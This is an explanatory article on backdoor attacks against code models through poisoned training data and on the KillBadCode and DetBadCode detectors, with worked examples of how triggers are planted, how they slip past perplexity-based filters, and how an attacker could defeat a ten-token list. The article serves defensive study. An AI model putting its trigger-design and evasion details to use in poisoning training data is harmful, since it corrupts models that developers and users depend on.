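# Suspicious-token detection against code backdoors, and why it flags benign tokens

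## Backdoors planted through training code, and what a detector has to find

A code model is a neural network trained on source code for a programming task, such as spotting defective functions, deciding whether two functions do the same job, finding code that answers a plain-English query, or repairing a bug. These models need a lot of training code, and most of it comes from public repositories and shared datasets that nobody has read through. Anyone who can get code into those collections can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Inserting altered examples into training data is usually called data poisoning.

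One family of defences searches the data for the trigger before anyone trains a model on it. Ordinary code is repetitive, so these detectors look for tokens (the names, symbols and word fragments into which software splits code) that are improbable under a simple statistical model of clean code. The main example is KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* at the software-engineering conference ICSE. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended it as DetBadCode.

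KillBadCode outputs a list of suspected trigger tokens and deletes the training samples that contain them. It measures only how unusual a token is, and uses this to identify likely triggers and poisoned samples. This can produce errors because an unusual token can appear in a clean sample, and a token in a poisoned sample may not cause the hidden behaviour.

### How a poisoned sample works

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. A function opens a connection with SSLv2, an insecure version of an encryption protocol, and a defect-detection model correctly labels the function defective. The attacker then adds one line, `int ret_val_ = 1726`, which sets an unused variable, and the backdoored model labels the same function non-defective. (The example puts a line of C in a Python function, but it still illustrates the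 attack.) To plant this backdoor, the attacker needs training samples that pair the trigger with the target output. Here, those samples are functions that contain the added line and carry the label "non-defective", whether or not they are defective.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) represents a backdoor as a pair of functions (t, r). The function t inserts the trigger into an input x, and r turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants. A poisoned training set mixes ordinary pairs (x, y) with altered pairs (t(x), r(y)). The attack succeeds to the extent that the trained model F satisfies F(t(x)) = r(y) on unseen inputs. The attacker's target can be static (the same output every time) or dynamic (for example, the correct output with an extra word in front).

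A backdoored model behaves normally on code without the trigger because training reduces the average error over all samples, and nearly all of them are clean. The trigger rarely appears in clean samples, so the model can learn to produce the attacker's target whenever the trigger is present, with almost no loss of accuracy on other code. Learning this also lowers its error on the poisoned samples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi saw this in a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a fixed trigger produced the attacker's chosen name 99.9% of the time. The model's F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) on clean test data was 37.3, compared with 36.4 for a model without the backdoor.

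The KillBadCode experiments show a similar result with CodeBERT, a widely used pretrained code model. On defect detection, accuracy averaged 61.9% with the backdoors and 63.5% without, and the backdoors worked on 99.24% of inputs carrying a trigger. A developer without a clean version of the model for comparison would have little reason to suspect a backdoor from a gap of that size.

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways poisoned samples can reach training data. An attacker can propose altered functions to a popular repository and hope that its owners merge them, or publish a repository and inflate its stars and followers until data collectors pick it up. Redistributing an altered copy of a known dataset gives the attacker more control over how much of the data is poisoned, but developers seldom use datasets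 from strangers.

### What the triggers look like

The KillBadCode tests use five poisoning strategies, drawn from three published attacks.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BadCode (fixed) | Adds the same short token to a function or variable name | `get_credential` becomes `get_credential_rb` |
| BadCode (mixed) | Adds one of five tokens, picked at random for each sample | `rb`, `xt`, `il`, `ite` or `wb` |
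| BNC (fixed) | Inserts the same statement, whose body never runs | `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` |
| BNC (grammar) | Inserts a newly generated statement, whose body never runs | `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");` |
| CodePoisoner (variable) | Renames a variable | `ret_Val_` |

*Backdooring Neural Code Search*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, introduces BadCode, an attack on code search models. Its two lead authors also worked on the KillBadCode paper. A code search model turns a query and each candidate snippet into vectors and ranks the snippets by how close they are to the query. The attacker picks a target word that programmers often search for, such as "file", and adds a trigger to training code whose description contains that word. The model learns to associate the two, so the attacker can later add the trigger to a vulnerable snippet to make it rank higher for queries containing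 the target word. In the paper's worked example, the target word is "URI", and renaming the variable `IPv6address` to `IPv6address_sh` moves a snippet with a known denial-of-service weakness from thirteenth place to first.

BadCode chooses its trigger tokens from those that occur most often in code described with the target word, discarding any that are also frequent for other target words. This method pairs "file" with `rb`, which is also the string Python programs use to open a file for binary reading. Clean code therefore contains `rb` too, and a detector that deletes every sample containing it will delete some clean code.

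BNC, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's attack, uses dead code as its trigger, meaning code that has no effect on what the program does. In the grammar version, a small set of rules generates a different statement for each sample. Each statement combines `if` or `while`, a mathematical function such as `sin` or `exp`, a comparison that is always false, and a printed message or an exception with wording from a fixed list. Compilers routinely strip dead code, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang, an industrial compiler, cannot tell that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, even at its highest optimisation level.

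People notice inserted code. *You See What I Want You to See*, an earlier attack on code search, inserted a logging statement inside a loop that runs zero times. When the BadCode team asked developers to pick out poisoned samples, the developers achieved an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect) on that attack but only 0.43 on BadCode. Reading every function in a large corpus is also impractical.

CodePoisoner, from Li and colleagues, can rename variables, replace a constant with an equivalent sum, insert dead code, or have a language model write a trigger to suit each sample. Sun and colleagues left the last three methods out of the KillBadCode tests. They excluded the language-model triggers because a person has to review the generated code.

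What a detector has to find differs a good deal from row to row. With fixed BadCode, a single token recurs in every poisoned sample. In the mixed version, each of the five tokens appears in only about a fifth of them, which leaves less evidence per token. A BNC trigger consists largely of tokens that any program might contain (`if`, `<`, `print`), but their combination in that place is odd. The triggers in all five rows add something to the code, unlike the trigger in *Poison with Style*, which is a programmer's coding style.

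Attackers also have a reason to prefer unusual triggers, and a predictability test relies on that preference. Li and colleagues require triggers to be rare, because a common one would set off the backdoor by accident and expose it. Wang and colleagues found that triggers built from rarer tokens succeed more often and misfire less.

### What the defender has to work with

KillBadCode and DetBadCode share a threat model in which the attacker can alter part of the training data but cannot control the training process or the finished model. The defender has a corpus that may contain poisoned samples and must decide what to delete before training, without knowing what kind of trigger to expect or how many samples contain it. The defender tries to remove as many poisoned samples as possible while losing few clean ones.

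The defender's one advantage is a small reference set of clean snippets in the same programming language. KillBadCode takes its snippets from CodeXGLUE, a public collection of benchmarks, and needs no labels for them. Having a clean set is a stronger assumption than it looks, because someone has to confirm that the snippets are clean, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker could supply a poisoned copy of an existing benchmark.

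Two older defences, both borrowed from image recognition, don't need a reference set but do need a model trained on the suspect data. Activation clustering takes the model's internal representations of the samples under each label, splits them into two clusters and treats a cluster as poisoned if it is small enough. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the representations vary most and removes the samples that lie furthest out along them. Both methods require the defender to first train the backdoored model they are trying to prevent. In the KillBadCode tests, this took 24 hours and 20 minutes for code repair, the slowest of the four tasks, while the statistical model inside KillBadCode trains in seconds.

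### The test data

The experiments use four public datasets. Devign contains C functions from two open-source projects, each labeled defective or non-defective. BigCloneBench contains pairs of Java functions, and the model has to decide whether the two functions in a pair are the same or similar code (clones). CodeSearchNet pairs Python functions with English descriptions. Bugs2Fix pairs buggy Java functions with their corrected versions, taken from bug-fixing changes on GitHub.

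| Dataset | Task | Training | Validation | Test | 1% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Defect detection | 21,854 | 2,732 | 2,732 | 219 |
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 90,102 | 41,514 | 41,514 | 901 |
| CodeSearchNet | Code search | 251,820 | 13,914 | 14,918 | 2,518 |
| Bugs2Fix | Code repair | 46,680 | 5,835 | 5,835 | 467 |

The sizes come from the KillBadCode paper. Li and colleagues give 41,541 for the BigCloneBench validation and test sets, so one of the two figures has two digits swapped. The attacker's target is "non-defective" for Devign, "non-clone" for BigCloneBench and a high rank on queries containing "file" for CodeSearchNet. For Bugs2Fix, it is a tiny malicious program that shuts down whatever runs it.

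The last column matters because the main tests poison 1% of the training samples, which is a lot of code to get into a public collection. An attacker may need far less. Wang and colleagues planted a working backdoor in models that write short descriptions of functions, using 20 poisoned samples among 454,451.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 samples, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector produces these invented counts:

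| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If a detector flags 90 of 100 poisoned samples and 495 of 9,900 clean ones, its recall (the share of poisoned samples it flags) is 90%, and its false-positive rate (the share of clean samples it flags) is 5%. Its precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) is 90 of 585, or about 15%.

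A 5% false-positive rate sounds low and 15% precision sounds terrible, yet both describe the same detector. The gap comes from the poisoning rate. If p is the poisoning rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is small, clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by so much that even a small F produces more false positives than true positives. With the 20 poisoned samples in 454,451, a detector that caught all 20 at a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 4,500 clean samples, for a precision below half a percent. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much clean code the defender can do without.

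Attack success rate measures the trained model rather than the detector. It is the share of trigger-carrying inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Li and colleagues count only inputs that the model had not already assigned to the target before they added the trigger. A model without a backdoor can still have a rate above zero, because it can give the target output by mistake. In the KillBadCode tests on Devign, CodeBERT models trained on clean data averaged 30.82%, so a defence cannot be expected to bring the rate much below 30% there. For code search, the measure is average normalised rank, which is the position of the trigger-carrying snippet in the results as a percentage of the list. A low value means that the attack worked.

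Recall, false-positive rate and precision are all calculated over samples, not tokens. KillBadCode removes a sample if it contains any token on its list of suspicious tokens, so listing one trigger token is enough to catch every sample that contains it, however many benign tokens are also on the list. Perfect recall therefore doesn't show how many of the listed tokens belong to the trigger.

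## What makes a token suspicious: predictability and the deletion test

KillBadCode identifies suspicious tokens by deleting a single token from a snippet and measuring how much more predictable the snippet becomes. A snippet is predictable if it is probable under an n-gram model, which is about the simplest kind of language model.

### N-gram models

A language model gives a probability to a sequence of tokens t₁ t₂ t₃ … by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

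P(t₁ t₂ t₃ …) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × …

An n-gram model simplifies this by ignoring everything except the previous n − 1 tokens. KillBadCode uses n = 4, so each token's probability depends on the three tokens before it. The probabilities come from counting. If the sequence t₁ t₂ t₃ occurs 200 times in the reference set, and t₄ comes next in 50 of those cases, then

P(t₄ | t₁ t₂ t₃) = count(t₁ t₂ t₃ t₄) / count(t₁ t₂ t₃ followed by anything) = 50 / 200 = 0.25.

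Counting alone gives a sequence that never occurred in the reference set a probability of zero, so one new sequence gives the whole snippet a probability of zero. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) point out in *On the Naturalness of Software* that a three-token model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has to estimate 10¹² probabilities, and that some sequences missing from one corpus will occur in another. Smoothing methods avoid the zeros by moving a little probability from sequences that occurred to those that didn't. An unseen sequence usually remains very improbable after smoothing, whether it came from an attacker or from a programmer whose project the reference set doesn't cover.

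### Cross-entropy, perplexity and the naturalness of code

The product of all these probabilities shrinks as a snippet gets longer, which makes it a poor way to compare snippets. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average number of bits per prediction:

H = −(1/m) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | the n − 1 tokens before it),

where m is the number of predictions. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Perplexity is 2 to the power H. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers call code natural when its perplexity is low.

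Hindle and colleagues tested whether real programs are natural in this sense. Using ten Java projects and two standard collections of English text, they trained n-gram models on 90% of the lines and measured cross-entropy on the other 10%, repeating this over ten different splits. Cross-entropy for English fell from about 10 bits with no context to just under 8 bits with long contexts. For Java it fell much further, to under 2 bits in some cases. The corresponding perplexity is roughly 4 for the most predictable Java and more than 200 for English. Most of the improvement came by n = 3 or n = 4, which is one reason KillBadCode uses n = 4.

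Java's syntax explains only some of this regularity. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine, cross-entropy was always higher than when they tested it on held-out code from the same project. Each project has its own names and habits. A 2016 reprint of *On the Naturalness of Software* gives a similar result for Ubuntu applications grouped by purpose, such as mail, graphics or sound. Cross-entropy was 3 to 4.5 bits within a group, and the medians between groups were 5 to 5.5 bits.

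Clean code can look unnatural because the reference set came from a different source or because the code contains an ordinary bug. *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* (2016) uses entropy to locate faults and search for fixes, with no attacker involved.

### The deletion score

Cross-entropy describes a whole snippet. To find out which token is responsible for a high value, the detector deletes one token at a time and measures again. If H is the cross-entropy of the full snippet and H₋ᵢ is the cross-entropy without token i, the deletion score is

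δᵢ = H − H₋ᵢ.

A positive score means that the snippet is more predictable without the token.

Take the poisoned function name `get_credential_rb` followed by an opening bracket. Ignoring the underscores, it splits into four tokens: `get`, `credential`, `rb` and `(`. Suppose that a two-token model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, has these invented probabilities:

| Prediction | Probability | Bits |
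|---|---|---|
| `credential` after `get` | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| `rb` after `credential` | 0.0001 | 13.29 |
| `(` after `rb` | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| `(` after `credential` | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| `rb` after `get` | 0.0001 | 13.29 |

The full snippet needs three predictions, because `get` has nothing before it to predict it from. Their surprisal totals 3.32 + 13.29 + 6.64 = 23.25 bits, an average of 7.75 bits per prediction.

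Without `rb`, the snippet reads `get credential (`. Its two predictions total 3.32 + 1.00 = 4.32 bits, an average of 2.16, so `rb` has a deletion score of 7.75 − 2.16 = 5.59. Without `credential`, the snippet reads `get rb (`. Its predictions total 13.29 + 6.64 = 19.93 bits, an average of 9.97, so `credential` has a score of −2.21. Deleting `rb` lowers the snippet's perplexity from 215 to about 4.5, while deleting `credential` raises it to 1,000.

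The trigger is improbable after `credential`, and it also makes the bracket after it less probable. Deleting it removes both effects and puts `credential` directly before the bracket, which is a common pair. In KillBadCode's four-token model, an odd token can affect its own predicted probability and those of the next three tokens.

### Sum or average

The division by m in the cross-entropy formula looks like a detail, but the test depends on it. Here is the same snippet scored both ways, for all four tokens:

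| Deleted token | Total bits | Score from total | Average bits | Score from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25 | | 7.75 | |
| `get` | 19.93 | +3.32 | 9.97 | −2.21 |
| `credential` | 19.93 | +3.32 | 9.97 | −2.21 |
| `rb` | 4.32 | +18.93 | 2.16 | +5.59 |
| `(` | 16.61 | +6.64 | 8.30 | −0.55 |

With totals, every token in the snippet looks suspicious, because fewer predictions contribute to the total when the snippet is shorter. With averages, only `rb` does. `rb` still has the highest total, so a detector that only ranked tokens within this snippet would pick out `rb` either way. But a detector using totals that adds up every positive score over thousands of snippets would give a lot of weight to brackets and other common tokens.

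A little algebra shows what the average does. If deleting a token saves d bits in total, its average-based score is

δ = (d − H) / (m − 1).

The score is positive only when deleting the token saves more bits than an average prediction takes. Deleting `credential` saves 3.32 bits, but the average prediction takes 7.75, so the score is negative. The same trigger also has a smaller score in a longer function. In a function with 200 predictions, saving 18.93 bits lowers the average by less than 0.1 bits.

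The detectors probably use the average cross-entropy per token rather than the sum, but the papers don't make this entirely clear. Hindle and colleagues divide by the length. The DetBadCode paper, by Yuan and colleagues, gives a sum in its text and an average in its diagram of the method. Its graphs fit an average better. They plot the scores of whole snippets on an axis from 0 to 3, and the changes from deleting single tokens on one from −0.8 to 0.8. The sum for a function of a few dozen tokens would be far above 3 bits unless nearly every token was almost certain.

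### Why a cruder model works better

Sun and colleagues found that KillBadCode worked better with an n-gram model than with CodeBERT or the much larger CodeLlama, even though large neural models predict code far better than n-gram counts do. They compared the three on the Devign defect-detection data with BadCode triggers. With the n-gram model, KillBadCode flagged every poisoned sample and 3.81% of the clean ones. With CodeLlama, it also flagged every poisoned sample, but it flagged 92.87% of the clean ones too. With CodeBERT, it flagged 59.87% of the poisoned samples and 65.24% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging samples at random.

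Sun and colleagues explain this by how much context each model uses. An n-gram model predicts from three tokens of context, so one strange token spoils the predictions around it. A neural model also uses the rest of the function, so an inserted `rb` changes its predictions little. As evidence, they list the tokens with the highest average scores under each model. `rb` comes first in the n-gram list at 0.0490, more than twelve times the score of the next token, `L`, at 0.0039. In the CodeBERT list, `rb` scores 0.0009, below `Context`, `Map` and `True`.

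(The paper calls these figures perplexities, but a perplexity can't be less than 1. They are more likely to be average deletion scores.)

The reference set is unlikely to contain `rb` at the end of a name like `get_credential`, and that is enough for the test to work. Sun and colleagues also write that a model trained on clean code has never seen trigger tokens, but this is an overstatement because clean code uses `rb` as a file mode.

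### ONION: judging each text on its own

The deletion test comes from *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a defence for English text. It relies on the fact that most text backdoors insert a word or sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings. For example, an attacker might insert the meaningless word "cf" into the middle of a film review as a trigger.

ONION works at a different stage from KillBadCode. It assumes that the model may already have a backdoor and cleans each input before the model receives it. For every word i, it computes

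fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the sentence under the language model GPT-2 and pᵢ is the perplexity without the word. It then deletes each word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence on.

This works fairly well on English. Qi and colleagues report that ONION lowered attack success rates by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. But even in English, the scores of triggers and ordinary words overlap. In their examples, the trigger "mb" scores 86.88 in one review, while the word "soccer" scores 86.90 in a clean one. Most of the words that ONION deletes by mistake are rare.

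Those mistakes do little harm in ONION, because losing one word seldom changes what a film review means. They matter more when a defender is cleaning training data. On the film-review data, ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean test sentences. A defender who discarded every sentence with a flagged word, as KillBadCode does with code, would lose all of those sentences. A function usually has more tokens than a sentence has words, so there are more chances to flag a benign one.

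Before KillBadCode, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) had applied ONION to code by replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model with the same design trained on source code. To illustrate how ONION behaves on code, Sun and colleagues trained their own code language model and scored every token in a short C function containing the planted statement `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`. The benign tokens `static` and `uint8_t` scored above the threshold of 0, and every token of the trigger scored below it, so ONION would have deleted the two benign tokens and left the trigger in place.

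The deletion test should be expected to do this with a trigger of several tokens. The planted statement is out of place, but its tokens follow one another normally, so deleting one leaves broken code. Suppose, with invented probabilities again, that `if` follows an opening brace 10% of the time (3.32 bits), that `(` follows `if` 90% of the time (0.15 bits), and that `(` follows an opening brace only 0.1% of the time (9.97 bits). Deleting `if` removes 3.47 bits and adds 9.97, so the snippet becomes less predictable and `if` gets a negative score. `static` is probably the opposite case, because a C function is still well formed without it.

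The choice of threshold isn't quite fair to ONION. Qi and colleagues recommend using clean samples to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt the model's performance, and they suggest 0 for defenders who have no clean samples. Sun and colleagues assume a defender who has clean samples. *MSDT* (2022), which describes another defence for text, gives the range of ONION's thresholds as −100 to 0. A low enough threshold would have caught the trigger in the C function, but it would also have flagged `static` and `uint8_t`, which scored higher than any trigger token.

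### Natural and planted code compared

ONION's failure on one function doesn't show whether triggers make code less natural in general. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained an n-gram model on a small number of clean Devign snippets. They made two poisoned copies of the snippets, one with the token `rb` and one with the dead code `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`, and plotted the perplexity scores of all three sets.

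Both triggers raised the scores, and the dead code raised them more, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its having more tokens. But the clean and poisoned scores overlapped so much that the researchers could find no good threshold between them. Many clean functions are less predictable than many poisoned ones, because a function's score depends mostly on its original code.

The shift may also be overstated. By their description, Sun and colleagues planted the triggers in the same snippets they had used to train the model. The model had already counted every sequence in the clean versions, so it would score them as more natural than new code. A model trained on other code would probably show a smaller shift.

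English text has the same problem with overlap. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) ranks the training examples in a film-review dataset by GPT-2 perplexity. A person would have to inspect the top 20,000 or so examples to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

KillBadCode's way round the overlap is to stop judging snippets one by one and add up each token's deletion scores across the whole corpus.

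Programmers also write dead code, which could be mistaken for a dead-code trigger. Sun and colleagues compared the perplexity of 20 clean snippets and 20 poisoned ones with and without their dead code. The difference was −0.267 for the clean snippets and 0.150 for the poisoned ones. They conclude that natural dead code, unlike planted dead code, fits its context. On that reading, the negative figure means that the programmers' own dead code made the surrounding code more predictable.

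The result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each group has only 20 snippets, and the paper gives one number per group with no measure of spread. The example of natural dead code is also strange. It is a Python function that calculates a discount and prints "No discount applied" if the discount type is "none". Sun and colleagues describe the print statement as unreachable, but it would run whenever another part of the program called the function with "none". If the other clean snippets are like this one, the test compared planted dead code with ordinary working code, which could be much easier to tell apart than planted and natural dead code.

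The comparison also removes all the dead code at once, whereas KillBadCode deletes one token at a time. When it did so in the C function above, no token in the planted statement got a positive score.

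## How KillBadCode turns token scores into a list of suspected triggers

KillBadCode runs the deletion test on every token in the suspect corpus, adds up the scores of identical tokens, and treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers. It then removes every sample that contains any of those ten.

### The algorithm

1. Train a 4-gram model on the clean reference set.
2. Split every snippet in the suspect corpus into tokens, using the tokenizer that comes with CodeLlama. (This step uses only the tokenizer, not CodeLlama itself.)
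3. For each snippet, compute the cross-entropy. Delete one token, compute the cross-entropy again, put the token back, and move on to the next one.
4. If a deletion lowered the cross-entropy, record the token and the size of the fall, which is the token's gain. Otherwise record nothing.
5. After the last snippet, add up the gains of identical tokens.
6. Sort the tokens by their totals and take the top k. The default is k = 10.
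7. Discard every sample that contains at least one token on the list.

In symbols, the total for a token t is

S(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H₋ᵢ(s)),

where the sum covers every snippet s and every position i at which t occurs. In the earlier `get_credential_rb` example, `rb` had a deletion score of 5.59 and `credential` had a score of −2.21. KillBadCode would add 5.59 to the total for `rb` and nothing to the total for `credential`.

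A token that occurs several times in a snippet gets a separate score for each occurrence. This helps detect triggers in variable names, because programs usually use a variable more than once.

Step 4 ignores negative scores. If deleting `static` makes one function more predictable and a thousand others less predictable, the total for `static` includes only the one gain. Counting the losses would probably give most common tokens a negative total, but Sun and colleagues don't report trying it.

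Step 7 does not use the scores. Once `rb` is on the list, KillBadCode discards every clean function that contains it, even where `rb` is perfectly predictable.

### Why adding up the gains helps

In a single snippet, a benign token can easily score higher than the trigger. Sun and colleagues give an example in which deleting the ordinary token `hex` lowers the perplexity more than deleting the trigger `rb` does. Over the whole corpus, however, `rb` has the higher total score.

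An invented example shows how this can happen. Poisoning 1% of Devign's training functions gives 219 poisoned samples. Suppose `rb` has an average gain of 0.2 in those samples, and `hex` has an average gain of 0.5 in the 10 functions where it is surprising. The last three rows change the numbers to show what else affects the total.

| Token (all figures invented) | Snippets with a gain | Average gain | Total |
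|---|---|---|---|
| `rb`, planted in 1% of Devign | 219 | 0.2 | 43.8 |
| `hex` | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| One of five mixed triggers | 44 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| `rb`, planted in only 20 samples | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| A common benign token | 10,000 | 0.005 | 50.0 |

`hex` has a larger gain than `rb` in any one snippet, but `rb` has a much larger total because the attacker planted it 219 times. An attacker has to repeat the trigger for the model to learn it, whereas an unusual identifier chosen by a programmer often appears in only one project.

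A token's total depends on both how often it has a gain and how large the gains are. When the attacker spreads the poisoned samples over five triggers, each trigger gets about a fifth of the total. With only 20 poisoned samples, `rb` falls below `hex`. It could still make the top ten, but by a smaller margin, and Sun and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 1%. The last row shows that a benign token with a tiny gain can outrank the trigger if it is common enough.

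If the scores are averages, they shrink as functions get longer, so a benign token that looks odd in a few dozen very short functions could outrank a trigger planted in long ones.

Adding up gains across samples doesn't help detect a token that never has one. In the C function that Sun and colleagues used to illustrate ONION, every token of the planted `if` statement had a negative score. If this happened in every poisoned sample, the statement's tokens would all have totals of zero.

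This doesn't seem to happen in practice. When the attacker planted a fixed dead-code statement in Devign, KillBadCode flagged all the poisoned samples and only 3.03% of the clean ones. A list of only benign tokens would have flagged about 3% of the poisoned samples too, so the list must have included at least one token from the planted statement. Most likely, some of the statement's tokens have gains in other functions or under the 4-gram model.

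### Why KillBadCode discards samples instead of editing them

Sun and colleagues reject the option of deleting the listed tokens but keeping the samples, which is similar to what ONION does with text, because the attacker has usually changed the output as well as the code.

The function that opens a connection with SSLv2 is defective, but the attacker added an unused variable and labeled the function non-defective. Deleting the variable would leave the wrong label in place, and training on the sample would teach the model to classify code that uses SSLv2 as non-defective. In the code-repair data, deleting the trigger would leave an ordinary buggy function paired with a "fix" that shuts down whatever runs it.

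This argument doesn't apply to every poisoned sample. Some functions that an attacker labels non-defective really are, so deleting the trigger would restore them completely. Deleting the trigger `rb` also restores the original pair in BadCode's attack on code search, because the attacker adds it to code that already matches its description.

But the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and editing works badly with dead code. KillBadCode may list only one or two tokens from a planted statement, and deleting those would leave the rest behind, probably as code that no longer compiles. Editing would also damage clean functions that contain a listed token.

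Discarding avoids these problems at the price of losing those clean functions entirely.

### The choice of n and k

Sun and colleagues tried values of n from 2 to 6. Recall levelled off as n increased, while the false-positive rate went up and down. Setting n to 4 gave the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate.

A larger n gives the model more context but also requires more data. Most sequences of five or six tokens in new code won't occur in a small reference set, whether an attacker or an ordinary programmer wrote them. That could explain why going beyond n = 4 didn't help. The list has only ten places, so the false-positive rate can change a lot when one common token enters or leaves it, which makes the ups and downs less surprising. The advantage of n = 4 over neighbouring values could also be partly luck for this reason.

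They also tried values of k from 5 to 25. Recall stopped rising at k = 10, and longer lists only flagged more clean samples. The top 25 tokens include the top 10, so a longer list can never flag fewer samples, clean or poisoned, but the experiment shows where recall stops rising.

A short list is a particular problem with mixed BadCode, which uses five trigger tokens. To catch every poisoned sample through its trigger, KillBadCode has to list all five, so k = 5 would leave no room for a single benign token. By the same reasoning, an attacker who used twenty trigger tokens would defeat a list of ten, which could include at most half of them. (The attack might also be weaker, because the model would have fewer samples from which to learn each trigger.)

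A defender can't repeat this experiment on a real corpus, because measuring recall requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so the practical choice is to use the published defaults. Yuan and colleagues recommend a 4-gram model, a list of ten tokens and the CodeLlama tokenizer, and say they validated these settings on the four tasks and five poisoning strategies they tested. They seem to have compared settings on those same attacks, so the main results may slightly overstate how well the defaults would work on a new attack.

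### The choice of tokenizer

The tokenizer matters more than it might seem. With the CodeLlama tokenizer, KillBadCode flagged every poisoned sample in all five Devign tests. Sun and colleagues then repeated the tests with CodeBERT's tokenizer:

| Attack | Recall, CodeBERT tokenizer | False positives, CodeBERT tokenizer | False positives, CodeLlama tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (fixed) | 11.81% | 15.83% | 3.81% |
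| BadCode (mixed) | 9.66% | 15.53% | 5.18% |
| BNC (fixed) | 8.31% | 14.62% | 3.03% |
| BNC (grammar) | 5.71% | 14.53% | 14.88% |
| CodePoisoner (variable) | 6.38% | 12.14% | 23.43% |
| Average | 8.37% | 14.53% | 10.07% |

With CodeBERT's tokenizer, KillBadCode flagged poisoned samples less often than clean ones in all five tests, so discarding the flagged samples would increase the poisoned share of the corpus. If 1% of a corpus is poisoned, discarding 8.37% of the poisoned samples and 14.53% of the clean ones raises that share to about 1.07%.

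Sun and colleagues explain that CodeBERT's tokenizer splits code into larger pieces, which may hide some triggers. This is a serious problem for the summing step, which only works if the trigger is the same token every time. If a tokenizer treated `rb` as a separate token in some names but joined it to neighbouring letters in others, the gains would be split among several tokens, and perhaps none of their totals would reach the top ten.

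This would explain why KillBadCode misses the triggers, but not why it flags poisoned samples less often than clean ones. A poisoned sample is an ordinary function with something added, so a list of irrelevant tokens should catch both kinds about equally often. Perhaps the attackers altered functions that were shorter than average or unusual in some other way. Sun and colleagues don't print the ten tokens on each list, which would be a simple way to check the explanation.

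### The choice of language model

The 4-gram model also beat two neural models, as described earlier. The times in this table show another reason to prefer it:

| Language model | False-positive rate | Recall | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 3.81% | 100% | 20 min |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 h 33 min |
| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 h 18 min |

Sun and colleagues' explanation, that a neural model's wider context masks the trigger, is plausible, but they test it only lightly. Their direct evidence is the list of average token scores, which has no scores for CodeLlama. The list also includes `getInstance` and `LinearLayout`, which are typical Java names, but Devign consists of C functions, so the scores probably come from a different dataset than the table above.

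Even under CodeBERT, `rb` is one of the ten tokens shown. If KillBadCode had used those ten as its list for Devign, it would have caught every sample containing `rb`, and recall would have been 100% instead of 59.87%.

The CodeLlama result doesn't fit the explanation very well either. To flag 92.87% of clean functions, its list must have included some very common tokens. Those tokens alone would also catch about 93% of the poisoned functions, if the poisoned functions resemble the clean ones. The chance of catching all 219 poisoned samples that way would be roughly one in ten million, so `rb` was probably on the list as well. If so, CodeLlama did respond to the trigger, and the false positives occurred because common benign tokens also had high totals.

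Some of CodeBERT's poor result may come from its tokenizer. A neural model normally needs its own tokenizer, and even the 4-gram model reached only 11.81% recall on this attack when it used CodeBERT's. CodeLlama is a fairer comparison because the 4-gram model already uses the CodeLlama tokenizer. Replacing the 4-gram model with CodeLlama raised the false-positive rate from 3.81% to 92.87%, so the choice of model matters even when the tokenizer stays the same.

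Limiting CodeLlama to three tokens of context would test the explanation better. If its false-positive rate then fell close to that of the 4-gram model, context would be the likely cause. The experiment with n from 2 to 6 varies the context only from one token to five. All of this evidence comes from one attack on one dataset, and a dead-code trigger might give a different ranking.

### Running times

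A function with 200 tokens needs 200 deletions. With a 4-gram model, deleting a token changes only the predictions right next to it, so each deletion takes little computation. With CodeLlama, a deletion can change the prediction of every later token, and the model has to process the rest of the function again, which is why the neural models take hours.

The table compares KillBadCode with DetBadCode and three older defences. DetBadCode's added filters take extra time. Sun and colleagues ran ONION with a version of CodeLlama.

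| Task | KillBadCode | DetBadCode | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 20 min | 25 min | 36 min | 37 min | 23 h 15 min |
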